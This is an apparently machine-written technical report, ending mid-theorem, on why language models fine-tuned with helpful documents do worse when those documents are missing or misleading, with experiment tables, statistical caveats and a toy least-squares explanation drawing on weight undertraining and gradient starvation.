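# Robustness of context-trained language models when supporting context is absent or misleading

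## Knowledge in the weights and information in the prompt

A large language model can draw an answer from its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts, or from its input, where a user or a program can put documents next to the question. Developers often fine-tune models on questions paired with helpful documents, which produces context-trained models. In use, however, helpful documents are not always available, and some of the documents supplied point to a wrong answer. Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026) ran the main experiment on this problem in *Information Abundance Paradox*. They found that training with relevant documents raised accuracy when good documents were present and generally lowered it when documents were missing or misleading.

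In this report, context is the text in the model's input other than the question, such as retrieved documents, files, and earlier conversation. Parametric knowledge is what the model can use from its weights alone. *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts* (2024) similarly distinguishes what a model learns in pretraining from what it receives when it answers. We also count what the model learns in fine-tuning as parametric knowledge, because fine-tuning changes the weights.

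### How training works

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the model reads a very large body of text and, at each position, assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of about 0.69, and a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, which puts more probability on the right token.

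This objective does not specify where the probability should come from. The model can lower its loss by copying a fact the passage has already stated, but it must rely on its weights if the passage never stated it. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) point out in *How Training Data Shapes the Use of Parametric and In-Context Knowledge* that models end up using both sources although no training objective explicitly requires this.

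Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues training a pretrained model on pairs of inputs and desired outputs. For an input x and an answer with tokens y₁, y₂, …, it raises the sum log P(y₁ | x) + log P(y₂ | x, y₁) + …, which is the next-token objective from pretraining applied to the answer. In context training, x contains both the documents and the question. Uzunoglu and colleagues computed the loss only on the answer text, so their models were trained to predict the answer given the documents and question, but not to predict the documents themselves.

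Ordinary fine-tuning updates every weight, which takes a lot of memory and computation for a large model. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) proposed a less demanding method, low-rank adaptation, which the main experiment also uses. It freezes a weight matrix W₀ and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A. The model computes with W₀ + BA, and training changes only B and A. If W₀ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers, while B and A together hold about 524,000 at rank 64, the rank used in the main experiment. B starts at zero, so the model is initially identical to the pretrained one. After training, the developer can permanently add BA to W₀, so that the fine-tuned model runs as fast as the original.

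The model computes with the sum W₀ + BA, so its behavior can change even though W₀ is frozen. Even a small BA can considerably change which stored knowledge the model uses in its answer.

### Attention and feed-forward layers

Most current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers with two main parts each. The first, attention, moves information between tokens. At each position, it computes weights over the tokens so far and mixes in information from them according to those weights. This is how information in a document reaches the position where the model produces its answer. The second, the feed-forward network (often called an MLP), then processes each position separately.

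Researchers often link a transformer's feed-forward layers to stored facts. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) observed that their equation is almost identical to that of a key-value memory, which compares an input with a list of keys and returns the values of the keys that match. On this view, each key matches a pattern in the text, and its value favors the tokens that tend to follow that pattern.

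Fairly direct experimental evidence supports the division. In *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on two tasks, with one part of the model frozen at its random starting values. In retrieval, the input lists up to 30 key-value pairs and then one of the keys, and the model must return the matching value. In memorization, the model must store about 262,000 random pairs in its weights. With the feed-forward layers frozen, retrieval stayed at 100% and memorization fell from 100% to 19%. A model whose attention was a fixed random mixture scored 11% on retrieval and 67% on memorization. Freezing the feed-forward layers also halves the number of trainable weights, which explains some of the drop to 19%, but the amount stored per trainable weight also fell, from 2.98 bits to 1.13.

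In *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026) trained one-layer transformers on a set of random 100-bit sequences and then on a second set, until the models had lost the first. They then restored the feed-forward weights from the first round of training but kept the new attention weights. Accuracy on the first set rose above chance without further training.

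It is a decent first approximation to say that attention retrieves information from the prompt and feed-forward layers store knowledge, but the two roles overlap. When Dong and colleagues froze only the attention weights that determine which tokens attend to which, memorization still dropped to 69%, and they conclude that the two parts collaborate in storing knowledge. They do not assign particular facts to particular neurons. Both experiments also used random pairs or bit strings in small models, which differ considerably from medical knowledge in a commercial model.

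### Where the context comes from

The usual way to supply context is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) introduced the method under that name. In its system, a retriever searched a copy of Wikipedia, split into 21 million 100-word chunks, for the passages closest to the question. A generator, which was a language model with 400 million parameters, then received each passage joined to the question and produced the answer. Lewis and colleagues fine-tuned the generator on questions with retrieved passages attached, so it was already a context-trained model in this report's sense.

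On Natural Questions, a standard set of factual questions, the best version scored 44.5%, while T5-11B, a far larger model answering from its weights alone, scored 34.5%. The generator still used knowledge in its own weights, though. When none of the retrieved passages contained the right answer, it answered correctly 11.8% of the time.

Retrieval has since become more elaborate. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes one-shot retrieval, described above, from agentic retrieval, in which the model issues its own searches as it works. *From Lookups to Lessons* (2026) notes that retrieval requires more storage and more computation when the model runs, and therefore tries to move retrieved knowledge into trained parameters.

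Retrieval fails in several ways. *Context Scaling* (2026) describes cases where the information a task needs exists somewhere but is "unavailable, distorted, poorly selected, or unused" when the model has to decide. Leaving information unused is a failure of the model. The other three failures affect what the model is given, so a test can reproduce each of them by changing the input.

### Five test conditions on one question

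One of the psychology questions in the main experiment reads, "Which of the following is most likely to produce symptoms similar to anxiety?" The correct option is hyperthyroidism, an excess of thyroid hormone that can make people restless and nervous. Another option is Addison's disease, in which the adrenal glands produce too little of their hormones, typically leaving the patient tired and weak. Only the text before the question and options changes between conditions.

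| Condition | Text in front of the question | Relation to the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting context | Hyperthyroidism involves an overactive thyroid gland that produces an excess of thyroid hormones. | Helps the model reach hyperthyroidism |
| Absent context | (nothing) | The model has only the question and options |
| Irrelevant context | In some industries, firms copy the prices that a dominant company sets. | Concerns something else |
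| Insufficient context | The thyroid and the adrenal glands both release hormones that can affect mood. | Right subject, but does not settle the answer |
| Misleading context | Long-lasting general malaise can look like the agitation of an anxiety disorder. | Points to Addison's disease |

The supporting sentence is quoted word for word from the experiment. The irrelevant and misleading sentences paraphrase real ones. The insufficient sentence was invented for illustration, because the experiment had no condition with insufficient context.

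The misleading sentence never mentions Addison's disease, but a reader who does not know the answer could easily follow the hint, since malaise fits Addison's disease better than it fits an overactive thyroid. Uzunoglu and colleagues, who call this condition "conflicting context", had another language model generate the documents and told it to steer toward a plausible wrong option without naming any option. In the full experiment, each question comes with eight one-sentence documents, each of which has to make sense on its own.

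The supporting sentence explains what hyperthyroidism is but does not mention anxiety. It helps a reader who knows what too much thyroid hormone does to a person, but is arguably insufficient for anyone else. The other seven sentences may well supply the missing information. Still, whether context is supporting or insufficient depends partly on what is already in the model's weights, so a test designer cannot decide this from the documents alone.

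FEVER, an earlier fact-checking benchmark on which Lewis and colleagues tested their system, makes similar distinctions. It labels each claim by whether Wikipedia supports it, refutes it, or does not contain enough information to decide. The main experiment tests supporting, misleading and absent context. It uses irrelevant context only in training, so it doesn't show how models handle irrelevant or insufficient documents at test time.

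### Measuring the difference

The basic measure is accuracy per condition, which is the share of a fixed set of questions that the model answers correctly in that condition. Because every condition uses the same questions, a difference in accuracy between two conditions comes from the context.

Context reliance is how far the answer follows the context when context and parametric knowledge disagree. Uzunoglu and colleagues measure it by the supporting–conflicting gap:

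gap = accuracy with supporting context − accuracy with misleading context

A model that ignores its documents has the same accuracy in both conditions, so its gap is zero. A model that always picks the option its documents support would score close to 100% in one condition and close to 0% in the other.

The gap is a reasonable proxy, but it has two weaknesses. First, it includes questions on which the model has little or no parametric knowledge. A model with nothing in its weights about thyroid disease has no knowledge to override when it follows a misleading document, but the gap still widens. Second, accuracy does not distinguish between wrong answers. A model that answers Addison's disease because of the misleading sentences scores zero, and so does a model that picks a third option for an unrelated reason.

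A model is context-dependent if it does well with supporting context but worse than a comparable model when the context is absent or misleading. Uzunoglu and colleagues call this "context addiction". A large gap between one model's scores with and without supporting context is not enough to establish it. That requires a second model, ideally one that differs only in the documents it received during fine-tuning.

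A single average over conditions can hide all of this. Consider two models with invented scores:

| | Supporting | Absent | Misleading | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95% | 50% | 20% | 55% | 75 points |
| Model B | 65% | 55% | 45% | 55% | 20 points |

The averages are identical, but which model is the better choice depends on how often each condition occurs in the application. Suppose 90% of questions arrive with good documents, 5% with none and 5% with misleading ones. Model A then answers 89% correctly and Model B 63.5%. If retrieval is poor, so that only 20% of questions arrive with good documents, 40% with none and 40% with misleading ones, Model A drops to 47% and Model B is ahead with 53%. The equal average is correct only for an application in which each condition occurs a third of the time.

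Model A's large gap is therefore not a defect in itself. Some questions have no answer in any model's weights. Lewis and colleagues mention one from a dataset of search queries, "What is the weather in Volcano, CA?", for which a model without a current source can only guess. Other answers change after training ends. With RAG, an operator can replace the document collection without changing the model, but this works only if the model follows the new documents where they contradict its weights. *Continuously Steering LLMs Sensitivity to Contextual Knowledge with Proxy Models* (2025) likewise considers it valuable to favor high-quality context, such as updated knowledge, but supports making reliance on context adjustable.

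Models also don't follow the context by default. According to earlier work summarized by Kim and colleagues, they tend to rely on parametric knowledge for facts they hold with high confidence and on the context for less familiar ones. This is sensible until a familiar fact goes out of date. In *Context-Parametric Inversion*, Goyal, Baek and colleagues therefore treat too little reliance on the context as the failure, because people add a document to a prompt to supply new information, and a model that answers from pretraining doesn't use it.

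## What happens when a model fine-tuned with documents loses them

Uzunoglu and colleagues fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on exam questions paired with helpful documents, then tested it on new questions without documents. It answered 58.4% correctly, compared with 64.1% after fine-tuning on the questions alone and 63.5% before any fine-tuning, so on this test, training with documents left the model worse than no fine-tuning. With misleading documents, it scored 28.5%, compared with 43.4% after fine-tuning on the questions alone and 36.9% before fine-tuning. It did become slightly better at using helpful documents, scoring 89.8% with them, compared with 86.6% and 85.4% for the other two versions.

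### How the experiment worked

The models came from Qwen3, Alibaba's family of open-weight language models, in five sizes: 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. The questions came from the health, economics, law and psychology parts of *MMLU-Pro*, a multiple-choice benchmark by Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024). They started from an older benchmark, removed every question that more than four of eight language models answered correctly, added harder questions from other sources, and used GPT-4-Turbo to raise the number of options from four to ten. About 83% of the questions have ten options, so random guessing is right roughly 11% of the time.

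MMLU-Pro has no training set, so Uzunoglu and colleagues fine-tuned models on 80% of each subject's questions and tested them on the other 20%. In training, eight one-sentence documents preceded each question. Of these, k were on topic and supported the correct answer, where k was 0, 4 or 8 depending on the group of models. The rest came from a different subject. Law and health exchanged documents, as did economics and psychology, so at k = 0 a law question came with eight sentences about health. A fourth group of models trained on the questions without documents.

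Everything else stayed the same. Each model was trained on the same questions and answers for five passes, with LoRA in both its attention and feed-forward layers. Five sizes, four subjects and four kinds of training make 80 fine-tuned models. Uzunoglu and colleagues tested each one on held-out questions from its own subject with supporting context, misleading context and no context, and counted an answer as correct only if it matched the right one exactly.

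The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the four subjects, for the smallest and largest models.

| Model | Test condition | Untuned | Trained without documents | k = 0 | k = 4 | k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | Supporting | 60.7 | 49.7 | 47.7 | 72.9 | 73.8 |
| 0.6B | Absent | 23.4 | 32.3 | 28.6 | 26.1 | 23.2 |
| 0.6B | Misleading | 15.3 | 26.9 | 25.6 | 11.0 | 8.9 |
| 14B | Supporting | 85.4 | 86.6 | 86.3 | 89.8 | 89.8 |
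| 14B | Absent | 63.5 | 64.1 | 64.7 | 62.3 | 58.4 |
| 14B | Misleading | 36.9 | 43.4 | 43.0 | 30.2 | 28.5 |

Fine-tuning with four on-topic documents gave nearly all of the benefit. Going from four to eight raised accuracy with supporting context by at most one point at any model size, and lowered it by 1.6 points at 1.7B. Accuracy without documents fell at every size, by 0.5 to 3.9 points. The largest drop was at 14B, where accuracy with supporting context did not improve.

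With misleading context, the 0.6B model scored 8.9%, which is worse than guessing. The k = 8 models scored even lower on law, between 3.8% and 6.0% at every size with misleading documents. Guessing would have scored higher, so the documents must be drawing these models away from the correct option. Gemini, the Google model that wrote the documents, recorded the letter of the option each misleading set was meant to favor, but Uzunoglu and colleagues do not report how often the models picked it.

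### Relevant documents against irrelevant ones

Comparing k = 8 with k = 0 gives the best evidence that relevance causes the effect, because extra text alone cannot explain the difference. Both kinds of model trained with eight documents per question, and the paired subjects had documents of similar length. The supporting documents for a typical question totaled 198 tokens in law and 201 in health, and about 171 in economics and 176 in psychology.

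This comparison also shows that the unfamiliar format of a question without documents can't account for much of the largest model's drop. The k = 0 models had never seen such questions in fine-tuning either, yet at 14B they scored 64.7% on them, slightly above the models trained without documents. At 8B the two scores were identical. The unfamiliar format may have lowered the 0.6B model's score, since k = 0 scored 3.7 points below training without documents at that size.

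Uzunoglu and colleagues tested whether scores moved steadily in the predicted direction as k rose from 0 to 4 to 8, treating each of the four subjects as a repetition. The p-value is the probability of a trend at least this strong if k made no difference.

| Change from k = 0 to k = 8 | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without context, in points | −5.4 | −3.6 | −5.3 | −1.7 | −6.3 |
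| p-value for accuracy without context | 0.0074 | 0.0068 | 0.0097 | 0.0645 | 0.0062 |
| Supporting–conflicting gap, in points | +42.8 | +25.6 | +23.3 | +23.6 | +18.0 |
| p-value for the gap | 0.0067 | 0.0084 | 0.0087 | 0.0074 | 0.0096 |

Nine of the ten trends are significant at the 0.05 level, all except that of the 8B model without context. Its accuracy was lower at k = 8 than at k = 0 in all four subjects, but only by a point or two in most of them, and the k = 4 scores do not fall in between. In law, for example, it scored 37.7%, 33.9% and 36.6% at k = 0, 4 and 8. The 8B result is consistent with a small effect or none.

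The evidence from these tests is weaker than nine significant results out of ten would suggest. Each test has only four subjects as repetitions, and Uzunoglu and colleagues report no correction for running ten tests. Elsewhere in the paper they use the Holm correction, which requires stronger evidence as the number of tests grows. Applying it separately to the five tests of each measure would not change which results are significant, but applying it to all ten together would leave none significant, because the smallest p-value is 0.0062 and the first threshold would be 0.005.

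The raw scores are stronger evidence. Without context, k = 8 scored lower than k = 0 in all 20 combinations of model size and subject. These results are not independent, because the model sizes share test questions and come from one model family, but noise alone would be unlikely to produce a lower score every time.

The gap widens for different reasons at different model sizes. In the 0.6B model, 26.1 of the 42.8 points come from higher accuracy with supporting documents. In the 14B model, only 3.5 of the 18.0 points do, and the other 14.5 come from lower accuracy with misleading documents. Larger models already made good use of supporting documents before this training, so they had less to gain from it.

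"Relevance" here combines two things, because the on-topic documents, unlike the others, both concerned the right subject and helped with the answer. No model was trained on documents that were on topic but unhelpful. The comparison therefore shows that helpful, on-topic documents cause the change, but not whether being on topic is enough.

### Training with documents against training without them

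In practice, a developer with a set of questions and answers has to decide whether to add documents before fine-tuning. The relevant comparison is between models trained with k = 8 and models trained on bare questions.

For the 0.6B model, adding documents to fine-tuning raised accuracy by 24.1 points with supporting context, but lowered it by 9.1 points without context and by 18.0 points with misleading context. For the 14B model, the gain was 3.2 points, and the losses were 5.7 points without context and 14.9 with misleading context. The gain shrank with each increase in model size, while the loss with misleading context stayed between 14.5 and 18.0 points. In this experiment, the gain was therefore much larger relative to the losses for a small model than for a larger one.

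Economics at 14B is the worst case. With supporting documents, the k = 0, k = 4 and k = 8 models all scored 84.9%, barely above the 84.2% of the model trained without documents. Yet context training reduced accuracy from 72.4% to 67.1% without documents, and from 56.6% to 47.4% with misleading documents.

Training without documents made models more resistant to misleading context than they had been originally, which explains some of the difference in that condition. At 14B, it raised accuracy under misleading context from 36.9% to 43.4%, while training with k = 8 lowered it to 28.5%. The 14.9-point gap between the two fine-tuned models therefore consists of a 6.5-point gain from training without documents and an 8.4-point loss from training with k = 8.

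### Context-trained models against the original

Whether fine-tuning damaged something the model could already do is a separate matter, and it requires the untuned model as the baseline. Without context, average accuracy at k = 8 was below the untuned model's at every size:

| | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent context, k = 8 minus untuned | −0.2 | −2.7 | −0.9 | −2.0 | −5.1 |
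| Misleading context, k = 8 minus untuned | −6.4 | −7.3 | −12.3 | −13.8 | −8.4 |

The first row's evidence for a decline "at every size" is weaker than that phrase suggests. Uzunoglu and colleagues do not state how many questions they tested, but nearly all of their percentages fit test sets of 183 law, 141 health, 152 economics and 139 psychology questions, or 615 in total. If these counts are right, the fine-tuned 0.6B model answered two fewer questions correctly than its untuned version and the 4B model four fewer, which is practically no change. The 14B model answered 29 fewer correctly, which looks like a real decline. The paper reports no significance test for this comparison.

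Results also varied by subject. In law, the k = 8 models did better without documents than the untuned models at four of the five sizes, by as much as 4.9 points at 8B. Fine-tuning evidently taught them something about law questions, but less than it could have, since at most sizes they were still well below the models trained without documents. The average fell because of the other three subjects, mainly economics.

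Fine-tuning can also lower accuracy for reasons unrelated to reliance on context. *Corpus Quality Improves, Retrieval Utility Does Not* (2026) reports a drop of 1.6 points on multiple-choice benchmarks after an ordinary LoRA fine-tuning recipe, even when each model answered in the prompt format that suited it best. Only 9 of 96 combinations of model and task improved. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) reports a larger loss in Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model used in this report. Its accuracy on MMLU, the predecessor of MMLU-Pro, fell from 40.2% to 33.6% after it was trained only to output the codes of relevant documents. The paper attributes this to training on a single narrow task without general data.

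The main experiment shows signs of such a general loss of accuracy. Training without documents lowered accuracy on bare economics questions at every size except 0.6B, and at 14B it lowered accuracy on bare health questions from 73.0% to 68.8%. Fine-tuning on a few hundred questions in one subject probably caused some of the fall below the untuned model. Comparisons between fine-tuned models are safer on this point because both models are subject to this effect.

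The result for misleading context is much better supported. The k = 8 models scored below the untuned models in all 20 combinations of size and subject, and the average drop was at least 6.4 points at every size. A general loss of skill is unlikely to explain the drop, because accuracy with supporting context rose.

### What the design leaves open

The eight documents were very short, totaling about 170 to 200 tokens, and each training example was limited to 1,024 tokens, including the documents and question. By comparison, a single passage in the original RAG system was 100 words long, and current systems often supply many such passages. The experiment therefore supports a conclusion about short, helpful documents, while claims about long context need other evidence, such as the same paper's pretraining study. With such short documents, the model also did not have to find one useful sentence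 among many pages, so the benefit of context training in ordinary retrieval could be larger or smaller than the 3.2 points at 14B.

Gemini wrote every document to order, which affects the scores in both document conditions. In *Blinded by Generated Contexts* (2024), models given conflicting generated and retrieved passages consistently favored the generated one, even when humans had labeled the retrieved one correct. The models it examined, such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, are old, but if the preference persists, documents from a search engine would sway models less than Gemini's did, and misleading context would lower scores less in practice. The comparison between k = 8 and k = 0 is less affected, because both groups received the same test documents.

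The supporting documents may also contain mistakes. The published instructions told Gemini to write sentences that support "the correct answer" to a multiple-choice question, but they do not show whether the prompt identified that answer. If Gemini had to work it out, some of these documents argue for a wrong option. This might partly explain why average accuracy with supporting context levels off near 90%, though the documents may also leave some questions unsettled. In either case, the measured accuracy would understate how well context-trained models use documents that do help.

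Training never included misleading documents on the question's own subject. At k = 8, every document a model saw supported the answer it was trained to give, so trusting the documents was never a mistake. Real collections contain errors, and a developer could deliberately add some to the training set. The fall to 28.5% therefore describes a model trained on uniformly reliable documents and does not show that context training makes such a fall unavoidable. This limit hardly affects the result for absent context, because there the model has no documents to trust.

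With 615 test questions, an average score near 50% has a margin of error of about four points either way, and a score for one subject has a margin of about eight. Comparing two models on the same questions is usually more precise, but how much more depends on how often their answers differ, which the paper does not report. The losses under misleading context are large enough to hold up despite this uncertainty, but the 8B model's loss of 1.7 points without context could easily be noise, and so could most differences within a single subject. Uzunoglu and colleagues describe repeated runs with different random seeds for their pretrained models but none for these fine-tuned ones, so it is hard to tell how much the scores would vary between training runs.

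In a multiple-choice test, the correct answer is always among the options, so a model without documents only has to recognize it, and a model with misleading documents can still see it. In free-form answering, the model would have to recall the answer, so losing the documents could hurt performance more. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4o scored 19% higher on MMLU-Pro when it reasoned step by step before answering. Uzunoglu and colleagues don't test whether reasoning first would help a context-trained model notice a bad document, or whether the model would still reach the wrong answer.

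Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026) independently tested several of these points in *Instruction Tuning with and without Context*. They updated all the weights of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using about 29,000 examples, and scored free-form answers on 11 datasets. With context in the prompt, the models trained with context scored 5.5 points higher on average than those trained without it. Without context in the prompt, the models trained with context scored lower. The tradeoff is therefore not limited to LoRA, Qwen3, multiple choice or a training set of a few hundred questions.

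The evidence on misleading context is less direct. One of the datasets contains passages with altered facts, and an answer counts as correct if it follows the passage. Context training raised accuracy on this dataset from 60.7% to 72.3% in Llama 3.1 8B, and by 12.8 and 21.0 points in the other two models. The models therefore followed altered passages more often, which would produce more wrong answers if the altered passage were an error in a company's files.

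## Why available context can reduce what the weights contribute

Uzunoglu and colleagues named their paper after their explanation for these losses. According to the Information Abundance Paradox, a model whose training input contains information relevant to the answer can lower its loss by using that information directly, so it has less need to encode the same information in its weights. The argument has four steps:

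1. Training lowers the loss by the easiest route.
2. Informative context is often the easiest route.
3. Once the loss is low, the route through the weights gets little gradient.
4. The model therefore leans on its context at test time and does badly when the context is missing or wrong.

The gradient has one number for each weight, which measures how much the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. These numbers determine which way training moves each weight and, in the simplest methods, how far. All four steps are plausible, but each has exceptions, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

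### Two signals for one answer

A least-squares problem shows how good context can reduce what the weights contribute. Suppose a predictor estimates a number y, which has mean 0 and variance 1, from two noisy readings of it. The reading m represents what the model's weights supply, and its noise has variance 1. The reading c represents the context, and its noise has variance 0.01. The predictor outputs a·m + b·c, with a and b chosen in training to minimize the mean squared error.

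Setting the derivatives of the error to zero gives two equations:

2a + b = 1
a + 1.01b = 1

The solution is a = 1/102, or about 0.01, and b = 100/102, or about 0.98, with an error of 1/102. The predictor barely uses m. When c is available, dropping m entirely would raise the error only from 0.0098 to 0.0099. Without c, however, using m would cut the error from 1 to 0.5.

The table shows the mean squared error of this predictor and three others. In the last column, c is a reading of a number unrelated to y.

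| Predictor | c describes y | c set to zero | c describes an unrelated number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with context | 0.01 | 0.98 | 1.95 |
| Trained without context | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Trained on both cases, told whether context is present | 0.01 | 0.50 | 1.95 |
| Trained on both cases, not told | 0.12 | 0.55 | 0.99 |

A predictor that always answers 0 has an error of 1. Without its context, the context-trained predictor has an error only slightly below 1, and with a false reading its error is almost 2. The predictor trained without context never has an error below 0.5, but changes to c cannot increase its error.

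A predictor can avoid this tradeoff when c is sometimes absent, provided it trains on both cases and its input shows which one applies. It can then use coefficients of 0.01 and 0.98 when c is present and put 0.5 on m when c is absent, matching the better specialist in each case. Without that information, it must use one pair for both, which is 0.34 and 0.66 when each case makes up half of the training data. A language model has that information because its input shows whether any documents precede the question. But the model can't detect whether the documents are true, and detecting that context is present doesn't reduce the error of 1.95.

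The example also shows how context training could leave a model worse off than before. A predictor that first trains without context arrives at a = 0.5. If it then trains with context for long enough, a falls to 0.01. The reading m is as good as before, but the predictor barely uses it. The example therefore covers how much a model uses its knowledge, not whether it stores that knowledge in the first place. It also covers only linear predictors. A more flexible one could compare m with c and give c less weight when the two are far apart.

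### What "easiest" means

Sutton, Sindelar and McCallum described this idea before large language models existed, in *Reducing Weight Undertraining in Structured Discriminative Learning* (2006), and called it weight undertraining. A few highly informative features can swamp many weaker ones and keep their coefficients too small, even if the weaker features are just as informative together.

In 1995, Dean Pomerleau described a neural network he had trained to steer a vehicle. On a dirt road, it drove well in one direction but swerved from side to side in the other. The network based most of its predictions on a ditch, which was always on the right in training but was on the left on the way back. It also had features that weakly detected the sides of the road, but it had not learned to steer by them.

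Sutton and colleagues reproduced the effect with logistic regression, a simple method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome. The sum of ten independent variables set the probability of a yes. An eleventh feature was that sum multiplied by α, plus a little noise. They trained the classifier on 1,000 examples, removed the eleventh feature at test time, and averaged the results over 100 random datasets for each value of α. Removing the feature made no difference when α was small, but when α was large, the classifier had come to depend on the feature and did much worse without it.

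This is a stronger result than the least-squares example, where c was the more accurate reading. Here the strong feature contains nothing that the ten variables lack, so with unlimited data and no other constraint, its ideal coefficient would be zero. The classifier probably used it because of regularization, a common penalty on large coefficients that Sutton and colleagues included. A single coefficient of 1/α on the strong feature has the same effect as a coefficient of 1 on each of the ten variables. The penalty is smaller when the classifier uses the strong feature, even though doing so needn't be the most accurate option.

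The success of their remedy supports the same conclusion. They trained separate models on different groups of features and then combined them. On a task of finding names in news text, this raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 85.45% to 86.61%. The combined model was a weighted average of the separate ones, so ordinary training on all the features could have produced the same coefficients, but it produced worse ones.

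The term "easiest" is still imprecise. If it means whichever route the model ended up taking, the first step of the argument is true by definition and explains nothing. In the logistic regression, α measures ease independently of the outcome. Language models have no such parameter, so testing the argument requires another way to tell which route is easier, either in advance or at least independently of the outcome.

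### When context is the easier route

In the main fine-tuning experiment, learning to read answers from the documents was very probably easier than storing facts in the weights. That skill helps with every exam question, while a fact that answers one question about thyroid disease rarely answers the next.

Uzunoglu and colleagues also give a theoretical argument about how much a model needs to store. Let τ be the task, which one can think of as the unknown rule behind the training data, and let W be the trained weights. The information that the weights hold about the task is

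I(W; τ) = H(τ) − H(τ | W)

where H(τ) is the uncertainty about the task before one looks at the weights, and H(τ | W) is the uncertainty that remains afterward. Now fix a context length k and a highest acceptable average error ρ. The parametric information frontier, 𝓘ₖ(ρ), is the smallest amount of information in the weights with which any model that reads k tokens of context can keep its error at or below ρ. (Strictly, it is the infimum, since the minimum may only be approached.) The definition allows every possible way of producing the weights and every possible way of predicting from them.

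A task might follow one of eight equally likely rules, any two of which sometimes give different answers. If the input never reveals the rule, a model that makes no mistakes has to store three bits in its weights to specify which rule applies. If the input always contains examples that identify the rule, the weights need no bits about it. They still need a general procedure for working out a rule from examples, but this procedure is the same for all eight rules, so it isn't information about τ.

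The main proposition is that the frontier never rises as context gets longer. If every short input is a part of a corresponding long one, then

𝓘ₘ(ρ) ≤ 𝓘ₖ(ρ) whenever k < m.

If a model achieves an error of ρ or less with k tokens, we can build a second model that reads m tokens, discards all but the k that the first model would have received, and then does exactly what the first model does. The second model has the same weights and makes the same predictions, so its error and stored information are also the same. The minimum storage needed with the longer context therefore can't be higher than with the shorter one.

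This shows that longer context permits a model to store less, but not that training will make it do so. Uzunoglu and colleagues themselves call the proposition an "achievability" statement. The model built in the proof ignores the extra context and stores exactly as much as before. Training minimizes the loss, not the amount of stored information, and a model with a longer context may reach a lower loss while storing just as much, or more.

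The proposition also doesn't account for the relevance of the additional tokens. It holds with equality if they are gibberish, so it can't explain why eight documents on the right subject had a different effect from eight on the wrong one. Explaining that requires knowing what training does in practice.

Their synthetic experiment tests this more directly. They trained small transformers (0.3, 1.5 or 7.5 million parameters) from scratch on four kinds of task. Each input contained worked examples followed by a query, and the loss covered only the query's answer. At test time, the examples followed either the correct rule or a consistent wrong one. For negation, which swaps 0s and 1s, the wrong examples left every digit unchanged. The supporting–conflicting gap again measures how much a model relies on its context.

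They also needed an independent measure of ease, and chose the average size of the gradient over all of training. Earlier work had connected smaller gradients with simpler learned functions. The last two columns of the table give the rank correlation between the number of examples and this average, and the p-value for a decrease. A correlation of −1 would mean that the average fell with every increase in the number of examples.

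| Task | Supporting–conflicting gap as examples are added | Rank correlation with gradient size | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitwise operations on 16 binary digits | Grows steadily | −0.41 | 0.004 |
| Rearranging a string of 8 letters | Grows steadily | −0.64 | below 0.001 |
| Mod-10 arithmetic, such as adding a fixed amount to each of 5 digits | Stays the same | +0.26 | 0.99 |
| Caesar cipher, shifting all 5 digits by the same amount | Changes only with the most examples | −0.16 | 0.07 |

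On the bitwise and string tasks, accuracy with wrong examples fell toward random guessing as the number of training examples in the prompt rose, and the effect was stronger in larger models. On the two arithmetic tasks, the models mostly did not become context-dependent, although the examples in the prompt were equally correct. Useful context alone is therefore not enough to make a model depend on it.

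The link to gradient size is less convincing. Gradients shrink when the loss is low, so a smaller average may only mean that the model got the answers right sooner, not that it learned a simpler function. The four tasks are also two similar pairs. The Caesar cipher is a special case of adding an amount to each digit, and the bitwise and string tasks both include operations such as reversal. The models also trained for 25 passes over the data on the bitwise and string tasks but only 10 on the arithmetic tasks. This can't explain the trends within a task, because the number of passes was the same for every context length. But it makes the contrast between tasks harder to interpret, since longer training might have produced context dependence in arithmetic too.

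The synthetic models were also never trained on queries without examples, so Uzunoglu and colleagues did not test that condition. Their experiment provides evidence about how the models follow misleading context, but not about how they would perform without any context.

### How much gradient the weights still get

A language model predicts a token by scoring every candidate and converting the scores into probabilities. If the right token has probability p, the derivative of the loss with respect to its score is p − 1. The size of this derivative is 0.7 at p = 0.3 and 0.05 at p = 0.95. Training on the answer adjusts the model's weights only through these scores, so if a document raises p from 0.3 to 0.95, the model learns roughly a fourteenth as much from the question as it would have without the document.

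Similarly, once the least-squares predictor relies on c alone, the gradient on the coefficient of m is 1% of its initial value.

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) coined the term gradient starvation for a version of this, in which the most frequent features in the data slow the learning of less frequent ones by taking gradient away from them. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) developed the theory for features of different strength. In its simplest demonstration, a network has to separate two groups of points in a plane. When no straight line separates the groups, the network learns a curved boundary that uses both coordinates. When the points are shifted slightly so that a straight line barely separates them, the network uses only the horizontal coordinate, although the curved boundary would leave a much wider margin for error. Longer training, several standard forms of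 regularization and a different optimizer did not help.

The paper also proves a theorem. Let s₁ and s₂ be the strengths of two features, with the first one stronger, and let z₂* be how strongly the fully trained network responds to the second. Then

dz₂*/d(s₁²) < 0

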